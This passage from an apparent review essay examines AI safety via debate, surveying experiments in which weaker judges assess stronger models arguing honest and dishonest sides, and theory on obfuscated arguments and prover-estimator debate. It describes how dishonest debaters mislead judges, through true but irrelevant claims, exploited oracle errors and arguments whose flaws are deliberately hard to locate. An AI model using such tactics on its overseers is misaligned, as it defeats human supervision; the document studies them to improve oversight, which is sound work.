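The judge had an oracle instead of verified quotations. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model with access to the description. The judge could ask whether the description supported an assertion, and the oracle was supposed to reply "yes" if it did, "no" if the description contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The experimenter varied how many questions the judge could ask. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

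| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

When the judges could not ask questions or verify anything, the 70B judge chose the honest side 98.1% of the time and the 8B judge 81.4%. Both did worse when they could ask a few questions. With two questions, each judge's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower.

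Some of these differences could be due to chance. In a rough calculation that treats the 318 debates as independent, the increases for the 70B judge are unlikely to be chance, but for the 8B judge only the increase at two questions is clear. The debates were not fully independent, because each question appeared three times and all the questions came from three worlds. The perfect score with twenty questions comes from only 39 debates. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were still 5.3%, it would lose all 39 about one time in eight.

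The experimenter then read debates that the judge had decided correctly without the oracle and wrongly with it. In about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, it had asked about a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle had called the claim false. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the Directorate had paid, but not whether anyone disputed the penalty. The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

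About 80% of the 8B judge's errors happened in another way. The judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received confirmation, and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

We can learn little about quotation checks from the oracle's errors, because a string match doesn't require interpreting a question. The experimenter also regarded these errors as more a flaw in the design than a deep problem with debate. A judge may also trust a debater because of a true but irrelevant statement. That danger is more general, and could easily arise when a judge sees a quotation labelled as verified.

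Something similar happens with computer programs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases in which a judge accepted a wrong solution to a programming problem. In 35–70% of them, depending on the models, the judge had worked through only the test cases that the debaters published. A debater can choose a test that is sound but misses the fault.

With no questions, and so no evidence that debaters could not forge, the honest side still won almost every debate before the stronger judge and about four in five before the weaker one. This counts against the premise, because if judges depended on such evidence, removing it should have brought their accuracy close to chance. Two debaters who know the facts seem able to inform a judge by disagreeing, even when nothing they say is verified.

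But the dishonest debaters may not have used their freedom to lie. In the one published exchange, the question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival. The honest debater says the blockade pushed the Compact into smelting iron, that iron output came to exceed its earlier bronze output, and that the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater accepts the claim about iron output but calls it misleading, and describes the lost tolls as a temporary setback. It could have invented a collapse in iron production, and the judge would have had no text to check this against. If debaters rarely forge evidence, removing the protection against forgery will do little damage.

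The debaters' training may explain this restraint. Khan and colleagues found that their models, trained to be honest and helpful, often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, even if told not to concede. Llama 3.3 is also tuned to act as an assistant. The experimenter acknowledged that better dishonest strategies might exist.

The answers themselves may also have helped the judge. In the published example, the correct answer gives a year and a percentage, while the wrong answer has no figures and sounds vaguer. The results include no unaided baseline, so they don't show how often a judge would have picked the correct answer without a debate.

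How easily a lie succeeds also depends on what the judge can already see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked at made-up objections to correct solutions in two kinds of task. In ARC puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule from worked examples, a false rule is hard to make plausible because it has to fit several examples. A false account of what a program does is easier to believe if the reviewer isn't running the program. The worked examples constrain a liar much as a quotation check does, without anyone certifying anything. In the debates about imaginary continents, the judges couldn't see the descriptions, so they could rely only on the debaters' consistency and their objections to each other.

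### Can a better judge make up for a missing source?

Although the 70B judge did well with no source and no check, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides evidence that a capable judge working alone needs at least one of them. In the experiment, which involved no debate, language models assessed statements with or without the document that the statements were supposed to agree with, and everything else stayed the same.

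One of their tests used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge catches and the share of supported claims it accepts, so chance is 0.5. Three judges of increasing capability, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document scored far higher than the best judge without it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest.

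An example from another part of the study shows why capability didn't help. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. The judge found nothing wrong with this sensible-sounding reply. When it saw the passages, one of which included a price range per square foot, it found the error.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a plateau across three judges does not prove that no judge could do better. The benefit of seeing the source was much smaller on some tasks, such as judging summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700. Of the 81 predictions they wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met the standard they had set, and outsiders cannot yet confirm when the predictions were written. But the comparison on the 1,100 claims does not depend on their theory, because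 they scored it directly against existing human labels.

For debate, this supports the critics on one point, that a judge who lacks a source needs information from it and greater ability is a poor substitute. But she can get that information without verified quotations. In the experiment with imaginary continents, two debaters who had read the source told the judge about it, and the stronger judge did far better than the weaker one even with no check. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a capable judge can learn from a dispute between informed debaters even if she could learn little from a single unsupported statement.

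Kumar and colleagues also measured how much of the source a judge needs. For 166 answers, they showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge still found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, though it made slightly more false accusations, and the result missed the standard they had set in advance. When they removed those sentences and showed the judge everything else, false accusations nearly tripled. The judge also made many more false accusations when given the source of a different answer than when given no source.

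This helps explain how judges could do well after seeing only a few percent of a story in verified quotations, since a small part of a text can be enough if it is the right part. Kumar and colleagues chose sentences by how close they were to the claim, whereas in a debate each side chooses the passages that suit it. The honest debater therefore has to find the passage that the dishonest one leaves out. In Khan and colleagues' debates, wrong verdicts most often happened because the honest debater failed to do this, even though every quotation had been checked.

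## Does debate still help when nothing is hidden from the judge?

If debate works mainly by passing on pieces of a hidden text, it should stop helping once the judge can see everything the debaters see. Several groups have run debates with nothing hidden, using judges who reasoned less well than the debaters or knew less about the subject. Their results bear on the objection's first premise, that judges in quotation experiments lack the text but not ability. Nobody disputes that this describes those experiments, but it counts against debate only if judges who lack ability benefit less from it than judges who lack only the text.

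### The failures that came first

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues detail the early failures that Valentine described. GPT-4 debated questions from ten public test sets, with another copy of GPT-4 as the judge. On nine of them, the judge did worse than GPT-4 answering alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions often lead people and models to repeat common falsehoods.

The baseline was hard to beat because it was the best result from several ways of prompting GPT-4, which already got more than 70% of the questions in each set right without worked examples. The team then tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. The debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively, though this is only the researchers' impression.

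The team also had GPT-4 debate in front of Claude 2, a less capable model. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, Claude 2 was no more accurate with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and recommended repeating the test with the next generation of models.

Debaters assigned a wrong answer also conceded in some debates on sets such as MMLU. Concessions show the judge which answer is right, so they should have raised accuracy. If they were common, the failures are worse than the accuracy scores suggest.

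### Weaker judges on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran the experiment on a much larger scale, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Debates lasted three rounds.

In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and software verified the passages they quoted from it. In five others, everyone saw the same question and the same two answers. These were MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, a set of school mathematics problems and a set of logic puzzles. For the mathematics problems, the answers were short programs, only one of which computed the right number. For the logic puzzles, they were chains of reasoning, and the researchers made the wrong one by negating statements in the right one.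 The ninth task used questions with images, which everyone could see.

With the article hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than unaided. No judge did as well as when it read the article. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with the unaided baseline, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
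| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that we can learn little about oversight from Gemini 1.5 Pro judging copies of itself. That leaves the two judges of intermediate strength, whose results they read as showing a small benefit or none. Even the small benefit is doubtful, because a standard correction for testing four judges would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, and GPT-3.5's is well above that.

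Debate beat consultancy much more consistently, on tasks with and without a hidden article. The image questions are a partial exception, because the researchers call the difference significant in their main discussion but not in an appendix. Neither cutting the debates from three rounds to one nor letting debaters choose the best of four drafts made a significant difference. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning gives less weight to the better reasoning it has been shown.

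### The same questions with and without an article

The nine tasks include two versions of GPQA, which come closest to a controlled comparison. In the plain version, the judge and debaters see a science question and two answers. In the other version, the debaters also see an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which is hidden from the judge, and they can use verified quotations from it.

Kenton and colleagues chart accuracy on each task but don't state the figures for these two versions of GPQA, and they test significance only for groups of tasks. Debate helped three of the four judges in the group that includes the version with the explanation, and one in the group that includes plain GPQA.

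Even a large difference between the two versions would be hard to interpret, because the explanation not only creates an information gap and supplies certified evidence but also gives the debaters the answer. Khan and colleagues thought debates on GPQA failed because the debaters did not know enough. An expert's explanation would give them the missing knowledge even if the judge could read it too.

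The explanation is also one-sided because an expert wrote it to show why one answer is right. The honest debater can quote almost any of it, while the dishonest debater can find very little useful to quote. In the invented model of quotations from earlier, this would put *p* close to 1 and *q* close to 0. The QuALITY stories contain plenty of misleading passages, so they give the honest debater much less of an advantage.

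An experimenter could separate these effects by adding a third version, in which the debaters read the explanation but have to argue in their own words, without quoting it. If judges did about as well as with quotations, the debaters' knowledge would account for most of the gain. If accuracy fell back to the level of plain GPQA, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

### How much depends on the baseline

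Results on the tasks with nothing hidden from the judge show that debate can beat consultancy without beating a judge who answers alone. Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, so they also tested open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

Open consultancy is a much harder baseline for debate to beat than ordinary consultancy. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be right 84% of the time in open consultancy but only 50% in ordinary consultancy.

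Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which the strong model defends the answer it prefers and a copy of it must defend the other. Open debate had no advantage in accuracy. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and the weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

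The errors were different, however. In open consultancy, judges believed the adviser about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more of the strong model's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. With invented numbers, suppose that a judge of open debates accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is

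0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.836, or 83.6%.

The judge of debates is slightly less accurate than a judge who believes everything, although she catches half of the errors. Which is the better supervisor depends on what the verdicts are for. Someone who just wants answers to questions may as well trust the strong model, but someone who uses the verdicts to train that model has reason to prefer the judge of debates, because training rewards each wrong answer the judge accepts. Kenton and colleagues did not train a model this way in this study, although some of the same researchers did in 2026.

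Both sides of the comparison are limited because they use only existing sessions in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model would have chosen. The strong model's mistakes in these sessions therefore fall on harder questions than average, which a judge is also more likely to get wrong.

### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues had another explanation for the weak results. Developers train and test language models mostly on answering questions directly, so a model may have had much more practice at answering than at judging debates. That would give the unaided baseline an unfair advantage, which some practice at judging might remove.

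One experimenter later tested this idea and posted the results on a forum. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and another model picked the most plausible wrong answer to pair with the right one. GPT-4o debated, and two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5, judged after training on debates together with the correct answers. The baseline was a "blind" judge trained on the same questions and answers without the debates. The comparison is good because both judges could learn about the subject from the training questions.

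Debate raised the accuracy of both weaker judges by about six percentage points. Without the training, GPT-3.5 judging debates never did better than the blind judge, whichever model was debating, though this may be partly because the blind judge had been trained. When the debaters and judge were the same model, debate helped GPT-4o mini but not GPT-3.5, and the result for GPT-4o was not significant.

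So at least some of the earlier failures may have happened because the judges lacked practice. But training a judge requires questions with known answers. A supervisor who cannot check the hard questions would have to train the judge on easier ones and hope the skill carries over, which this experiment did not test.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) changed the form of the debate as well as the task. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, then says whether it agrees, and both explain their positions over two rounds. A weaker model acts as the judge, seeing the problem and the solution throughout, and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

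The problems were 976 programming tasks from a competition dataset and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers could grade the judge by checking each answer against test cases or a stored solution.

They graded it by macro-F1, because a judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate when most solutions are correct. To calculate it, one first takes the solutions that really are correct. Precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the correct solutions that it accepts. These combine into

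F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. For example, if 70% of solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. Gains in macro-F1 are therefore not directly comparable with the gains in accuracy in other experiments.

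The researchers tested five pairs of models. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and the change in the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points, from open consultancy to debate.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
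| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. It approved them 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting correct solutions about as often as before. To test whether the extra computation could explain this, the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, but that did not close the gap with debate.

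Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the solution. For gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for Qwen3-4B it was better by less than a point. Second, the judge had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairs, the judge did some checking of its own in most of the verdicts it got right. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it mostly summarized what the two sides had said.

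Rebuttals didn't help the judge. A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as one that read the whole debate, and in the successful pairs their verdicts matched 94–99% of the time. For labelling solutions, the researchers recommend a single independent critique, which takes less compute. They leave open whether further rounds would be useful in training.

They also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that they cannot fully separate their two conditions from general differences in capability. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the results cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough.

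These tasks hide nothing, but a judge can still check a critic's claim by inspection. If the critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can trace the program on that input. The worked examples in an ARC puzzle allow the same kind of check. The critic mainly tells the judge where to look. Experiments without hidden text can therefore still give the judge evidence to check, so programs and puzzles have not yet tested skeptics' prediction that debate will fail without such evidence.

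The critic was also free to agree with the proposer and was never assigned a false verdict to defend, so it argued for a wrong verdict only when it was mistaken. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, so the judge was largely adopting the critic's opinion. That is useful if the critic is honest, but we can learn little from these results about a critic that tries to mislead.

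### People judging unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues ran debates without an article, so the judges had nothing to inspect. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns each and up to 100 words a turn. The debaters relied on what the model had learned in training, and no software checked their claims.

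The 507 human judges were English speakers recruited online and divided among five versions of the experiment. Each judge chose one of the two statements, read a debate or a consultancy about them, and chose again. In one version, the second choice was between a related pair of statements, to test whether any correction carried over. In two others, the judges then discussed the question, either with other participants or with two language models. The table gives the judges' answers before any discussion.

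| What participants read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result is the rise from 41.3% with consultancy to 57.6% with debate, which is significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). It comes from only some of the 507 people, and the percentages are consistent with 92 having read a debate and 80 a consultancy.

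The debate group also started at 41% accuracy, ten points below the other group, which may exaggerate the benefit of debate. People who start at 41% and then guess afresh will end up near 50%, so more than half of the 16-point gain could occur without anyone learning anything. However, many participants started with a mistaken belief about the subject, and people tend to keep such beliefs rather than guess again. Chance could also explain the difference in final accuracy, 57.6% with debate and 48.8% without, in groups of this size.

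The two discussion groups help to settle this, because their members also read a debate and answered the question again before talking to anyone. Combining them with the main group gives roughly 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. They started close to chance, so guessing again cannot explain much of the rise, and by a rough calculation luck is unlikely to explain it either. Debate probably raised their accuracy by around ten percentage points. It is less certain that debate helped more than consultancy, because so few people read a consultancy.

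Even so, 59% is far below the 88% that human judges reached with hidden stories and verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The studies differ in their judges, their questions and the length of their debates, but critics would point to a further difference. Carro's debaters had to keep to a consistent line, so a reader who knew nothing about the subject had to choose between two coherent accounts and could check neither. For one topic, the false account was that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Khan and colleagues had predicted trouble in this situation, and accuracy a little above chance is roughly what one would expect if they were right.

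The model judges scored much higher before debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, changed the most, dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%.

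Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, to make them more like people with prior opinions. When given false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after reading the debates, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the judge had to answer from the assigned point of view but revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The researchers acknowledge that the results may partly show how each model handled these conflicting instructions, and that no subject experts verified the statements.

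### Why the results differ

These results may arise because debate helps mainly by giving judges information they lack. Carro and colleagues favour this explanation for their own results, since their human judges lacked the facts and their model judges mostly had them. A tournament by Kenton and colleagues between debaters of different strengths also supports it. When an article was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate with stronger debaters. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' strength made little difference, although the true answer was still easier to defend than the false one. The finding that judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive may therefore not apply much beyond tasks with hidden texts.

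The programs and puzzles don't fit this explanation as it stands, because the judge had all the information. A counterexample counts as missing information only in the sense that the judge had not thought of it. A better explanation seems to be that debate helps when it gives the judge something she can use and would not have found alone, either because she couldn't see it or because she didn't know where to look.

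Another explanation is that the differences in ability were too small. This is plausible for Gemini 1.5 Pro judging copies of itself and for some of Carro's model judges, which were close to the debaters in ability. But a larger gap doesn't reliably produce a larger benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Qwen3-4B scored 13 points below its debaters when solving problems alone and gained nothing from debate, while Qwen3.5-35B scored less than 9 points below its debaters and gained at least 7 points. This supports the earlier doubt about Julian Michael's argument that the benefits of debate grow with the gap in expertise.

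There is also good evidence that model judges can be poor at checking what debaters tell them. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, often missing a flaw that the honest debater had pointed out. Twelve wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. Six involved an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer, and only one depended on a fact that the judge could not have settled without verified outside information. A tool for certifying evidence would therefore not have helped with most of these errors.

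Debate beats consultancy on almost every task, including those where debate does not beat an unaided judge, because consultancy is a weak baseline. But that weakness cannot explain the gains on programs and puzzles, where the consultant defended its own solution and debate still did better.

The first premise therefore supports the critics less than it seems to. Debate can help a judge who can see the whole problem but reasons less well than the debaters, provided that she can follow and check the decisive objection. When she can't, the results are poor, as they were for Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B. Kenton and colleagues call it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and judge a superhuman system's arguments. If they can't, human supervisors may be closer to those small models than to the judges in the hidden-story experiments.

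## Do research, policy and superhuman tasks lack anything to check against?

The objection's third premise is that no text settles real oversight questions. Khan and colleagues rejected this premise because they expect useful debates to rest on something the judge can verify. The theory of debate partly supports them. Its inventors wanted a debate to end in a claim small enough for the judge to check, but they did not require the judge to check it against a document. However, later researchers found arguments in which neither debater can find the small claim that matters, so the judge's ability to check it doesn't help.

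### How a dispute narrows to one claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport service, without comparing beaches, climates and prices. If both debaters chose their strongest points, the result of this exchange is evidence about all the exchanges they left out.

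The same method works for a calculation that no judge could do herself. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion billion. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and so on. After about sixty steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Until then, the judge has only had to add and subtract.

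Irving and his co-authors prove that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to fast calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

So a debate can settle a question without any text that contains the answer. But Irving and colleagues say that it needs a reliable last step. Two people can't usefully argue about a coin toss, for example, if nobody ever reveals the coin. When a question involves more material than the judge can read, the debaters may show her parts of it, but debate works only if they cannot falsify what they show. The quotation check in later experiments meets this condition, which was part of the theory from the start. Critics can still ask how often real questions meet it.

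### Pixels that the debaters cannot forge

The 2018 proposal included one experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two search programs acted as debaters and could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, up to a total of four or six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but not change them. Like the later experiments with stories, this one used an information gap, because AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people and could not easily stand in for a superhuman debater.

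The table shows how often the judge picked the correct digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its answer | Debate, liar commits to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to commit to an answer, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. So the improvement doesn't come simply from narrowing ten options to two.

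Both versions of the debate used genuine pixels. With four pixels, debate without commitment raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and requiring commitment added another 25.5. Much of the benefit therefore came from a rule about arguing rather than from the certainty of the evidence, and such a rule would be just as easy to impose in a debate about policy.

The liar succeeded mostly with a few digits, often passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because the debaters could only reveal pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Quotations have a similar weakness, because a debater cannot quote the absence of an event in a story.

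The researchers also built a version for people, in which two debaters discuss a photograph of a cat or a dog and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob that it is a blade of grass. If either lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a debater who lets a claim pass in effect admits that it is true. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they only played it informally. If they are right, the possibility of a single check can keep debaters honest about many claims that are never checked. That would matter in research, where a judge might be able to pay for one replication but not fifty.

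### A final check that is not a document

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to real work. One model writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library of existing code. The programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up which version is running.

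The documentation in this example is genuine, and a quotation from it would pass any check, but the documentation describes the wrong version. The judge looks up the decisive fact herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the judge mathematically as an oracle that answers small questions, and they let human judgement play this role. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat such judgements as defining what is correct. The third premise therefore doesn't undermine the theory, which doesn't require a text. But the theory doesn't estimate how often people get the small questions wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they have not solved.

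Zhang, Foster and Sedoc allow for a person who makes mistakes, though in their setting the person questions a single model. They count a check as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass it. For instance, if a conference timetable breaks one of its 20 requirements, an organizer who checks one at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. They leave this limit to be worked out for each application, and it is hard to see how anyone would do that for a dispute about economic policy.

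### When neither debater can find the flaw

An organizer who chose requirements at random would have to check 19 of the 20 to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Debate is supposed to spare the organizer this work, because an opponent who knows where the conflict is can point to it. The obfuscated arguments problem arises when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but doesn't know where the error is.

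Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after people in their experiments had debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. She picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and supports her answer, then repeats the process. She doesn't need to know which of her sub-claims are false. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't easily tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

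Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. Quick tests show that it is not prime. To deny this, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot reliably say which unless she can factor the number. If the dishonest debater divides the range further, a judge who examines one small part of it will almost certainly find no factor there.

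This question does have a short, decisive check, since anyone given a factor could confirm it by division. The debate fails because neither debater can find a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found the false physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

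Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano show two that already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 74%. They also point out that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer but can't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Experts rely on concepts and intuitions built up through experience. An AI system may have the same difficulty. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, even if the system's own version of its reasoning is short, the version that people could judge may be far too long for it to produce.

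Short stories rarely cause this problem, because a debater who knows that a claim is false can search the whole text for the passage that refutes it. Honest debaters often failed to present that passage, but it usually existed. The physics debates had no such text, and Michael and colleagues list the lack of quoted evidence among the ways those debates differed from their own study. We therefore can't infer much from success with short stories about how often obfuscated arguments would defeat an honest debater in research. This seems a better reason to doubt the quotation results than the absence of an authoritative text.

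### What prover-estimator debate requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, and does not have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement settles the question. The prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

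Suppose there are five subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each an 80% probability of being true. The prover picks one, says that 80% is too low, and a person checks it. If it is true, the prover gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it is false, the prover loses 0.8. On average it gains

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

The dishonest prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself.

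The protocol requires the honest prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim its argument depends on. It also requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover, and according to the published formula, this requirement grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. So a debate about a hundred studies would have to group them first.

The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, because an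 error in any step invalidates it. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10, ignoring constant factors.

If an argument is unstable, a dishonest prover still cannot win on average, but an honest one may lose even when its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than letting a dishonest prover win. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for less exact subclaims. Their guarantee applies to the debaters' average rewards rather than to each verdict, and they leave tests with language models to later work. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability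 wrongly.

### Research: should a conference accept this paper?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the originals then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a conference should accept one of these papers.

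Much of the evidence is on record. The agents left code, data and logs, and the reviewers wrote down their reasons. A judge could confirm in a few minutes that both papers broke the conference's formal requirements. She could also confirm that the agents tested hypotheses on small datasets, which they assembled by hand or generated. For one of the papers, though, she would need special access. The original is not yet public, so Kirgis and colleagues have withheld the agent's paper and its detailed logs.

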